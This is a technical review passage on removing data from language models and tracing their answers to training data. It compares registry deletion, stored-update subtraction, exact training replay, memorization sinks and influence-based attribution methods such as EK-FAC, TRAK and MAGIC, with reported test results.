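| System | Old facts | Correct answers | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole matrix | Kept | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| TANSAR without the rule check | Kept | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| TANSAR | Kept, but excluded by rules | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Hopfield memory | Kept | 76–78% | 22–24% |
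| Hopfield memory | Deleted | 100% | 0% |

Reading the whole matrix failed because of crosstalk. TANSAR avoids this by choosing a few entries from the registry and adding up only their terms. The Hopfield memory did at least as well once it no longer contained the old facts, and Abdulla and colleagues acknowledge that tracking edits is what removes the contradictions.

An operator might therefore need only the registry and the rules. Deleting an entry from a Hopfield memory changes the softmax weights of all the others to what they would have been if the entry had never been stored. A list of separate entries thus also allows exact removal, without the matrix's crosstalk or rounding errors.

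### Similar keys and limited capacity

Facts about similar subjects have similar keys, so deleting one changes what the matrix returns for the others. Abdulla and colleagues prove that deleting entry m changes the output for entry j's key by exactly:

−βₘ(kⱼ·kₘ)vₘ

Here βₘ is the deleted entry's weight, which was 1 in the two-entry example. There, deleting entry 1 changed the output for entry 2's key by −0.6 × (2, 1), or (−1.2, −0.6). This change removes the crosstalk that entry 1 added, so it is part of a correct deletion.

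In tests with 1,024 entries, the median change was between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the output. For the entry most similar to the deleted one, the change averaged between 8 and 18 percent, depending on how the keys were made. The program still identified the right value for every remaining entry.

Abdulla and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees the program will read an entry correctly, and prove that a deletion never invalidates this guarantee. But the condition is so strict that no entry met it in tests with random values, although the program read at least 98 percent of the entries correctly. An entry without the guarantee could in principle be misread after a deletion, if the deleted entry's crosstalk had been cancelling out another's.

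Crosstalk also limits capacity. If the entries have equal weights and their values are at right angles, keeping the average squared crosstalk below ε² requires:

n ≤ d(1 + ε²)

where n is the number of entries, d is the length of a key, and each value has length 1. With keys of 2,048 numbers and ε = 0.5, the limit is 2,560 entries. At the 20,000 entries used in the CPU timing test, typical crosstalk would be at least three times as large as the value itself. A program can often still pick the right value from a known list, but the raw output is mostly noise.

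### Why exact attribution stops at the injected vector

TANSAR adds a vector to the language model's hidden state. The vector is the exact sum of the terms from its chosen entries, so an operator can list how much each entry contributed. The operator can't use this list to explain the text that the model then writes, because later layers combine the vector with everything the model learned in pretraining. When TANSAR finds no acceptable chain of facts, it adds nothing and the model answers without it, possibly with the old fact. All the remaining contradictions in the test on linked facts arose this way.

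Deleting an entry also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop giving the answer. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied a 382-million-parameter model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorising them. After they deleted a fact and its known aliases, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of cases with the database switched off. With it switched on, the figure was 0.7 percent for the released database and 13.6 percent for databases with many similar entries. For example, after they deleted the fact that Washington, D.C. is the US capital, the model retrieved the answer from an entry on the seat of government.

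These answers don't show that the deletion failed, since the counterfactual model would have the same remaining entries. But a request to remove information may require the operator to find and delete those entries too. An ordinary language model would probably give the deleted answer more often with the database off.

### Kathleen: tracing each output byte by erasure

Subtraction can also identify the source of an answer. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) describes a small model that predicts text one byte (usually one character in English) at a time. Its "notebook" is a single vector of 2,048 numbers. At each position, the model combines a key made from the previous seven bytes with a fixed random vector for the next byte, and adds the result to the notebook. A gate that depends only on nearby bytes sets the size of each addition.

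Fountzoulas hid five facts, each a six-byte key and a six-byte value, in random filler text. The model then had to complete a value from its key. To erase a fact, the program used the text to recompute what that fact had added to memory, then subtracted it.

| Length of text | Accuracy before erasure | Erased fact | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% |

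Chance was 3.8 percent, so the model could no longer recall the erased fact. To find the source of an output byte, the program erased each of the five facts in turn and measured how far the byte's score fell. The largest fall identified the right fact for every correct output byte, whereas guessing would be right a fifth of the time. Fountzoulas gives no figure for incorrect output bytes, which an operator would probably most want to trace.

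The method works cleanly because the notebook adds its output directly to the next-byte scores, so a fact's effect on a score is its own term. In TANSAR or a memory layer, the output passes through further layers, and the separate effects of entries may not sum to their combined effect. If two entries contain the same answer, erasing either one alone might change almost nothing. The operator would also have to rerun the later layers for every entry tested.

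For longer texts, Fountzoulas adds a rule that shrinks the notebook slightly at every write to keep noise from building up. Plain subtraction would then remove too much. Since the gates depend only on the text, a program could calculate how much of a fact remains, but it would also have to undo the shrinking that the fact's own writes caused in earlier entries.

The model in these tests had about 212,000 parameters. When Fountzoulas attached a notebook to a model of about three million parameters that predicts whole words, the notebook helped little, probably because the same run of words seldom recurs exactly. Large language models may also benefit little, because they work with words and pieces of words. The notebook contains only the text the model is currently reading, not what the model learned in training.

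## Dense weights with a complete training log: stored updates and exact replay

An operator can keep a complete write log for a conventional model without memory slots. Every training step changes nearly all of the dense weights, so storing the changes takes a lot of space. A log that stores only each step's settings can be tiny, but the operator then has to rerun the training to undo anything.

### Subtracting stored updates

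Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, stored the changes. During training, their program lists the examples in each batch and saves the update Δ that the batch made to the weights. To remove an example, it subtracts the update of every batch b that contained it:

new weights = final weights − Σ Δ(b)

They tested this method, which they call amnesiac unlearning, on an image classifier. They checked for traces of the removed images with a membership inference attack, in which a second program predicts from a model's outputs whether an image was in the training data. The attack recognised 97.5 percent of the chosen images before removal and none afterwards. When they instead continued training on the remaining images, the attack still recognised 9 percent after one pass through the data, and the figure reached zero only after three.

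A rate of zero doesn't show that the result matches the counterfactual model. Such attacks usually flag some images that a model has never seen, so a rate of zero may mean the subtraction removed too much. Graves and colleagues also caution that these attacks don't measure how much information remains in a model.

Subtracting a batch's update also removes what the model learned from the other images in the batch. Subtracting the updates from up to 1 percent of the batches left accuracy close to its original level. Removing a whole class of photographs affected about 6 percent of the batches, and accuracy fell but recovered after a little more training. With 50,000 images in batches of 64, removing eight images, each in a different batch, would affect about 1 percent of the batches.

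The method has the same weakness as subtracting a write from a slot. Later batches would have produced different updates if the model had never trained on the removed batch, as Graves and colleagues acknowledge. The problem is worse with dense weights because every later batch uses all the weights that the removed batch changed.

### Why few developers could store the updates

A complete log stores one number per parameter for every training step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters outside its n-gram tables, and its pretraining took roughly 447,000 steps. At two bytes per number, the updates to those parameters would fill about 490 million gigabytes.

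Storing updates takes even more space in federated learning, where many users' devices train copies of a model and a server combines their updates. According to *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning* (2025), the server would have to store an update from every user in every round.

An operator can save space by storing updates only for batches that contain data someone might later withdraw. Gogineni and Nadimi (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, instead kept only part of each layer's update. Subtracting these partial updates did less damage than subtracting full ones, so their image classifiers needed no further training. However, the part of each update that they did not store stays in the model.

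### Estimating an update from a saved checkpoint

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, write that, to their knowledge, no one has used amnesiac unlearning on a large language model. Their alternative, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), needs only checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers routinely save during training. It has three steps:

1. Take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data. Call its weights θ₀.
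2. Train this checkpoint on the unwanted data alone, which gives the weights θ₁.
3. Subtract a multiple of the difference from the final model:

new weights = final weights − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α sets the strength of the removal. The operator can also add a similar vector computed from a small sample of the data to be kept, to help preserve the model's other knowledge. The computation required depends on the amount of unwanted data, not on the length of the original training.

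The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is an estimate of how the data changed the model. It shows how the data would have changed an earlier version, whereas a stored update is the actual change.

Rezaei and colleagues compared MSA with six other methods. In the RESTOR test, a model trains on false statements about well-known subjects, and removing their influence should restore its earlier knowledge. In the TOFU test, the model has to forget 20 of 200 invented authors. The TOFU row below gives the share of answers about these authors that another language model judged closest to those of a model trained without them.

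| Test and model | Before removal | MSA | Best other method | Trained without the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTOR, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 64.0% | 49.2% | 64.8% |
| RESTOR, OLMo-2-7B | 37.6% | 47.8% | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| TOFU, OLMo-2-7B | 14% | 42% | 30% | 99% |

MSA recovered most of the lost accuracy on RESTOR. It matched the counterfactual model much less closely on TOFU, but that test is demanding because a model that has never read about an author has to make up an answer.

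The checkpoint can come from well before the unwanted data. OLMo-2-7B had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before the tests, and a checkpoint from the 500-billion-token mark still raised its RESTOR accuracy to 45.7 percent. In a test that removed four books out of 29, however, this early checkpoint lowered the model's score on the remaining books to 0.51, compared with 0.65 for the latest checkpoint.

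MSA works less well from a checkpoint saved after the model has seen the data. In one experiment, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the invented authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. MSA worked well with checkpoints saved before the first stage but did worse on several measures with one saved between the two stages. An operator therefore needs to know when each piece of data entered training. Rezaei and colleagues recommend that developers keep an index of this, which would amount to a write log without the weight changes.

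### Recording how to repeat each step

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, records everything needed to repeat the training exactly. The system divides each batch into microbatches that fit in a GPU's memory, adds up their gradients, and then updates the weights once. For every microbatch, it writes a record of 32 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Checks that the microbatch contains the right examples in the right order |
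| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to an update |
| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the shape of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects damage to the record |

The tag is too short to recover the identifiers from it, so a separate file lists them in full. In the largest test, the whole log took up about 200 bytes per microbatch, and this file made up 84 percent of it.

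The log contains no weights or updates. To recover the model at a given step, the operator needs a checkpoint, the training texts, and a computer that performs the same arithmetic. The last requirement is strict because computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Abdullah X therefore fixed the software versions, GPU type and number format, and turned off features that let the software choose among faster methods of calculation. All the tests used a single GPU. Large models train on thousands of GPUs, and communication between them adds more variation.

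### Replaying without the removed examples

To remove examples, the system finds the first step that used any of them and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step. It then makes a copy of the training data without those examples and repeats the rest of the run. Wherever the log lists a removed example, the system inserts a dummy text and multiplies its training error by zero. The dummy keeps the microbatch the same shape but contributes nothing to the gradient.

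Abdullah X adds the errors of the examples in a batch rather than averaging them, so each example's contribution to the gradient doesn't depend on how many texts remain in the batch. If the program averaged the errors of four examples, removing one would change the divisor from four to three and increase the effect of the others by a third.

If an update would have used only removed examples, the system skips it, because AdamW can change weights even when the gradient is zero.

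The test of exactness compares this replay with a second run that still has access to the removed texts but also gives them zero weight. The two runs must match throughout, by induction. They start from the same checkpoint, and each microbatch uses the same texts, dummies, seed and learning rate in both. If their weights and optimizer state match before a microbatch, both runs therefore do the same arithmetic and match after it.

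A single unrecorded source of variation would invalidate the argument, so Abdullah X tested it on three models. Every number in the weights and the optimizer state matched. Replaying the original run with nothing removed also reproduced the original model exactly.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers compared in the weights | 162 million | 2.78 billion | 1.50 billion |
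| Examples removed | 1,013 of 20,256 | 1,013 of 20,256 | 400 of 4,000 |
| Size of log | 1.3 MB | 4.1 MB | 1.0 MB |
| Log as share of one checkpoint | 0.200% | 0.037% | 0.019% |
| Original run | 370 s | 3,183 s | 1,723 s |
| Replay | 311 s | 3,136 s | 1,715 s |

An amnesiac log for the Pythia 2.8B run would have needed about 7 TB for its 1,266 updates, 1.7 million times as much space as the small log. But the small log is useless without checkpoints, and these percentages compare its size with that of only one checkpoint. In the Pythia 160M run, the system saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Six checkpoints the size of the first would take 3.9 GB, about 3,000 times as much as the log.

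The replay with nothing removed is the best evidence that the log is complete, because it was compared with the original model. The match after a removal shows that the system doesn't need the removed texts, but both runs used largely the same code, so they could share a mistake.

Neither test shows how much a model forgets. The Llama model gave the correct answers about the removed authors an average probability of 0.168 before the removal and 0.167 after it. This small change probably reflects how little the model had learned, since its probability for the authors it kept was only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a separately trained reference model. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting, partly because the tests didn't include the model's scores before it was trained on any of the authors.

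### How much of the run must be repeated

Replaying Pythia 2.8B's training to remove 5 percent of the examples took 99 percent as long as the original run. The removed examples were scattered at random, and one of them appeared in step 2, so the system had to start from the beginning.

Suppose that a run uses each example once and that the m removed examples are at random positions. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches, which have the same average length by symmetry. The stretch before the first removed example therefore averages 1/(m + 1) of the run, and the operator has to repeat the rest:

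expected share to repeat ≈ 1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1)

| Removed examples | Expected share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

This is the best case, since it assumes a checkpoint immediately before the first removed example. When training passes through the data more than once, the operator has to repeat more of the run. The Llama model went through its examples five times, so even a single removed example would first appear in the first fifth of the run, and the operator would have to repeat about 90 percent of the run on average.

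Replaying takes much less compute when the unwanted examples all appear late in training. For one such request, the Pythia 160M system could start from step 750 of 1,266 and repeat 41 percent of the run. An operator could therefore put the data most likely to be withdrawn at the end of training.

That order may be a bad choice for an operator who removes data by gradient ascent. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports on language models trained on the same four datasets, with the position of one dataset varied between models. Gradient ascent on that dataset lowered the log probability of its responses by 14.9 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on it first, but by only 2.9 in one that had trained on it last.

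Full replays may still be practical for finetuning. The Pythia 2.8B run took less than an hour on one GPU, and a company could repeat such a run overnight after collecting a day's requests. But Abdullah X tested only single requests, and all the runs started from pretrained models, so a replay could not remove anything learned in pretraining.

### Several models "without this data"

After an operator removes some examples, a system can train on the rest in several ways. Abdullah X compared three on Pythia 160M. One run kept the removed examples' places in the batches and filled them with dummies, another left the places out and used smaller batches, and the third moved later examples forward to close the gaps. All three runs used the same remaining texts but produced different weights.

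The table gives the Euclidean distance between the weights from the dummy method and those from each of the two alternatives.

| Examples removed | Share of run repeated | Distance with smaller batches | Distance with gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203, late | 41% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 203, middle | 80% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 20, early | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 1,013, random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight. With smaller batches, the distance grew with the length of the replay and hardly depended on the number of examples removed. The likely cause is rounding, since in exact arithmetic smaller batches should give the same weights as dummies. Closing the gaps is a bigger change, because it puts examples into different batches and may reduce the number of updates.

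None of these models is the only correct counterfactual. Closing the gaps is arguably the most natural way to imitate a developer who never had the data, since that developer would have had no gaps to fill. Dummies are better for isolating the effect of the removed examples, because they keep the rest of the run the same. An operator who promises exact removal needs to say which procedure defines the result.

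### What slots would add

Storing the changes becomes practical with slots because each step changes so few numbers. An operator with such a log could also do without periodic checkpoints by restoring the old values step by step, back to the point just before the unwanted write. The system for Pythia 160M, by contrast, might have to go back up to 249 steps further than necessary to find a checkpoint.

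Slots might also reduce the number of steps to replay, because the operator could reuse the recorded change for any step that read no affected slot. The expected share of steps to recompute would then be at most m/(m + 1), although the earlier estimates for sparse memory finetuning suggest that the saving could be small.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Abdullah X tested this combination. It would still need the seeds, learning rates and fixed hardware that a dense replay needs, because the operator has to recompute the affected steps exactly.

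### Assigning neurons to documents before training

A developer can also decide before training where a document's influence will go. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) do this with neurons, the individual units in a model's hidden layers. They wanted a model to learn general skills from repeated texts without memorizing them word for word.

In the first design, repeated texts changed only one group of neurons and all other texts changed only the rest. The model learned less well, and removing the first group damaged it further. To see why, suppose a model should output 10 and a memorising neuron already contributes 4. The other neurons then learn to contribute only 6. If the developer removes the memorising neuron, the output falls to 6, whereas a model that never had that neuron would have learned to output 10.

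Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network. Even if a text changes only one group of neurons, removing that group doesn't recover the model that would have existed without the text. The same problem could affect memory slots if a developer trained the dense weights at the same time, because resetting a slot wouldn't undo what the dense weights had learned in response to it. Lin and colleagues avoid this by freezing the dense weights.

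The design that worked better keeps 70 percent of the neurons in each hidden layer active for every text. The other 30 percent form a pool of "sinks", and each text's identifier selects the same 30 percent of the pool whenever the text recurs. Training on other texts tends to erase a text's details from the shared neurons, but the text's sinks keep them because they are inactive for most other texts. Further training on the text then does less to restore those details in the shared neurons. The rest of the model also depends less on each sink because that sink is usually inactive.

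In a small test, a model with about 344 million parameters was trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories shown once. With ordinary training, its prediction error on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When the researchers trained it with sinks and then removed the sinks, its error on those stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones. Predictions for new stories were about as good as with ordinary training.

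In these results, the method greatly reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it. It also depends on consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it was much less effective at 50 percent.

Removing the whole pool affects every document at once. To remove one document at a time, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, chose the sinks for each text according to its source. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each hidden layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and a random number generator seeded with the article's title selects 100 of the sinks. Anyone with the title and the generator can work out an article's sinks without a log, much as they could compute a phrase's rows in an n-gram table.

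To remove an article, the system stops using that article's sinks and activates those of the most similar remaining article. After removal, the model lost the facts that appeared only in the removed articles and kept the facts that other articles also contained, as did a model retrained without the removed articles. In a second experiment, with the sinks for the Harry Potter books switched off, further training on part of the books restored the model's knowledge no faster than it taught a model that had never seen them. When an ordinary gradient method was used to remove the knowledge instead, it came back within ten training steps.

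The sinks show where an article's influence should be, but they don't record when the model learned from it or what the weights were before. The developer also has to define the sources in advance. If each website is one source, for example, this method can't remove a single page. And to use an article's knowledge, the system must work out which article a question concerns and activate the right sinks.

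Switching off an article's sinks leaves the information in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest zeroing those sinks' weights for permanent removal, but their experiments only switch sinks off. On average, about 75,000 articles share each sink, so zeroing one article's sinks would also remove about 1.25 percent of every other article's sinks. After 80 such removals, about 63 percent of all sinks would be zeroed.

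## Training-data attribution: estimating influence when no write was recorded

A developer who kept neither the weight updates nor the records needed for a replay can still estimate which training examples affected an answer. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each example changed one chosen measurement of the finished model, such as the log probability of "1911" after a question about the Harrow Street library. A write log doesn't include these effect sizes. The examples can include pretraining data. In recent tests, the estimates ranged from almost exact to no better than chance.

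### What a score predicts

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight that multiplies its error during training. Normal training uses a weight of 1 for every example, and a weight of 0 removes the example. The operator wants to know how the measurement would change if one weight went from 1 to 0. An exact answer requires retraining, so most methods compute how fast the measurement changes near a weight of 1 and assume it keeps changing at that rate down to 0.

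Suppose a model has one parameter and learns the average of the numbers 2, 4 and 12, which is 6. With a weight of w on the 12, it would learn (2 + 4 + 12w)/(2 + w). Near w = 1, this value rises by about 2 per unit of w, so the predicted value without the 12 (w = 0) is 6 − 2 = 4. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3. With thousands of examples, the error from removing one would be tiny, but it grows when the operator removes many together.

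Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one data mixture with another are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. They also note that the scores of several documents don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing the group.

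### Influence functions

The classic method is the influence function. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the influence of example z on a measurement f as:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ is the model's weights, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's error. The minus sign is there because extra weight on the example would push θ in the direction opposite to this gradient. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. It measures how strongly the rest of the data counteracts a push in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse gives the distance θ would move. The gradient ∇f(θ) converts this movement into a change in the measurement, f. A positive score means that more weight on the example would raise f.

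For the number 12 in the averaging example, ∇L is 6 − 12 = −6, while H and ∇f are both 1, so the influence is 6. Removing one of the three examples lowers its weight by 1/3, so the predicted change is −1/3 × 6 = −2.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true for large models. H is also far too big to compute, with 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters, so EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time. Another method, TRAK, uses random projection to shrink each example's gradient to a short list of numbers before comparing it with the query's gradient.

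### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods don't assume that training has reached a minimum. They follow a change in one step through all the later ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the standard formula estimates how the error on a query would change if training had left example z out of step t:

change ≈ η ∇ℓ(query)ᵀ (I − ηH_T−1) … (I − ηH_t+1) ∇ℓ(z)

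Omitting the example at step t changes the weights by the learning rate η times the example's gradient. Each bracket carries this difference through one later step. The identity matrix I would pass the difference on unchanged, and ηH is the part that the later step corrects. The query's gradient then converts the difference left after step T − 1 into a change in error.

This formula gives the correct result for the earlier single-slot example, in which write A moved a slot halfway from 0 to 10 and write B then moved it halfway to 20, leaving it at 12.5. With a squared error, A's gradient is −10, H is 1 and η is 0.5. Leaving A out changes the final value by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (−10) = −2.5, which gives 10, the same value as replaying the writes without A. The match is exact only because the error is quadratic. In a neural network, the bracketed terms are approximations that get worse with larger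 changes.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly by going backwards through the training run. It starts from the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final model weights and optimizer state. At each step, it recovers the state before the update, calculates how each example's weight in that batch affected the measurement through the update, and carries the gradient back one step. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all steps.

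Storing every intermediate model would take too much space. MAGIC instead recovers each one by rerunning the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint, according to *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning. MAGIC therefore needs much the same records as the exact replays in Abdullah X's system. It doesn't need a log of weight changes, but an operator who has only a finished model can't use it.

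### Text search and the costs of each method

The simplest approach searches the training data without using the model. BM25, a standard formula from document search, ranks training texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A search for "Harrow Street library 1911" would quickly find pages containing those words. This would show that the answer was available in the training data, but not that the model had learned it from those pages.

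| Method | What the operator keeps | Work for one new query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word index of the training texts | One search, without the model |
| Gradient similarity | A checkpoint and, optionally, a compressed gradient for each example | One gradient, compared with every example's |
| EK-FAC influence | The same, plus curvature estimates for each layer | The same, with a curvature correction |
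| MAGIC | Training data in order, settings, random choices and checkpoints | A backward pass through the whole run, at 3 to 5 times the cost of training |

For a single query, MAGIC can still need the least compute of the gradient methods. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. The order reverses with many queries, because MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for each one, while the others can reuse most of their work.

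Stored gradients take up a lot of space even after compression. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can reduce the gradient for one layer to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, a model with 200 such layers would need about 1.6 MB for each training example. A log needs less than that, 1 MB, for a whole batch in Lin and colleagues' work. The program ran on four GPUs with models of up to 110 billion parameters. Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on about 170 million times as much text.

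### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers have to retrain models to find out whether the estimates are right. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each containing perhaps 1 percent of the examples.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and measure how the result for the query changes.
3. Predict the same change by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
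4. Rank the subsets by predicted change and by actual change, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The size of the predictions doesn't matter. If a method predicts changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the real changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it scores 1 even though every prediction is ten times too small. The test also uses random subsets, while an operator investigating a wrong answer cares about a few particular documents.

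MAGIC scored 0.97 when Ilyas and Engstrom finetuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and removed 1 percent of the finetuning data. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Later studies with smaller models found that MAGIC's accuracy depends heavily on how much training it has to cover. Each "backward pass" in the table goes through the whole finetuning run.

| Training that MAGIC covered | Model | LDS |
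|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, 500 queries with 500 backward passes | 92 million parameters | 0.995 |
| The same queries with 100 backward passes | 92 million parameters | 0.545 |
| 100 steps from a checkpoint, four tests | 152 million parameters | 0.86–0.99 |
| A full run of 30,518 steps from scratch | 86 million parameters | 0.17–0.22 |

The first two results come from Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. A single backward pass can score a weighted combination of queries, so they chose 100 informative combinations and estimated the individual scores from those. Each pass also needed an extra forward calculation. The method used four fifths fewer backward passes but lost nearly half of the accuracy.

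The last two results are from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a study of models learning arithmetic. In the full run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step. Even at 0.4 percent, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps, and 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores finite, but they still barely predicted the results of retraining.

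Lee and colleagues also trained on the same blocks of text with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated across runs, with correlations of at most 0.09. Broader patterns were consistent, such as which type of arithmetic text the model was most sensitive to. A score for one document therefore describes one training run, and an operator can't estimate it by training a similar model.

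### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues tested the trajectory formula on single examples instead of random subsets. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the actual change with the formula's estimate. Leaving out an example this way is similar to removing its share of a logged write.

The largest avoidable error came from assuming plain gradient descent, as the usual formula does. This ignores the running averages of AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use. When Deng and colleagues included these averages in the formula, the correlation between estimated and actual changes rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, in both cases at the lowest learning rate they tried.

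Most of the remaining error came from treating each later step as linear, while rounding and differences between GPU runs contributed little. The linearization error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the omission. For Llama 3.2-1B, a learning rate 12 times higher reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.28. On two small image classifiers, the estimates near the end of a run ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

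### Changing the data that the scores identify

A developer might use attribution to find the examples behind an unwanted behaviour and remove them. Luo and colleagues tried this with four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no answer. They used EK-FAC to find the finetuning examples that should most encourage or discourage it, then deleted or doubled the weight of 2.5 percent of the data and retrained the models.

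Neither deleting nor doubling the selected examples consistently worked better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction from what was predicted. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and rewrote the responses to decline or to answer, the behaviour shifted as intended, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. The method had therefore found examples where changing the response would affect the behaviour, even though removing them didn't reliably do so.

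Matlin and colleagues recount a similar case from a 2025 project that used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model. Dropping the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21 percent. Penalising small groups of high-scoring tokens during training instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Many of the high-scoring documents were mostly harmless, so deleting them whole removed a lot of useful text.

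### Text search against gradients

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that BM25, a text-search method, beat influence methods at finding the sources of facts on two earlier benchmarks but did worse on a third. Those benchmarks differed in several ways, so Yu and colleagues built one in which they could change one property at a time.

One experiment taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and tested whether each method could find the documents that stated a fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 percent of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found under 10 percent, and EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the experiment added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the documents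 that stated the fact. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

An influence score predicts the effect of removing a document, which is a different task from finding the documents that state a fact. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, so a low score for each could be correct. A text search would list all 50, which would probably be more useful to an operator who wants to correct the fact.

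Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the gradient methods. When a model already gives a training token a probability of 0.99, the token's error is small and so is its gradient. The words that state a well-learned fact then contribute little to a document's score, and irrelevant words outweigh them. Using the gradient of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), makes the 0.99 token's contribution 100 times larger. In a separate benchmark based on real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the new gradient, the resulting loss of accuracy rose from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. For EK-FAC, it rose from 30 to 46 percent when they used the new gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

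Different methods can also give quite different lists of documents for the same answer. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five datasets. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same type, such as two that use gradients. Between types, it exceeded 65 percent only when one method compared words and the other used a text-embedding model. An auditor's choice of method can therefore determine which document is blamed, and the comparison doesn't show which method is right.

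### Tracing one part of a model

Most attribution methods score the output of the whole model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead score a single component whose function researchers can identify. In their version of the influence formula, f measures how well the component performs its function, and the gradients and Hessian cover only that component's parameters.

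They applied this to induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B the next time A appears. In four small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, many of the highest-scoring training samples were repetitive XML or LaTeX code. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 percent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

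However, the samples mainly affected when the heads formed, since the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them. This may be because copying repeated patterns helps predict almost any text, while a fact about one library could depend on a handful of documents.

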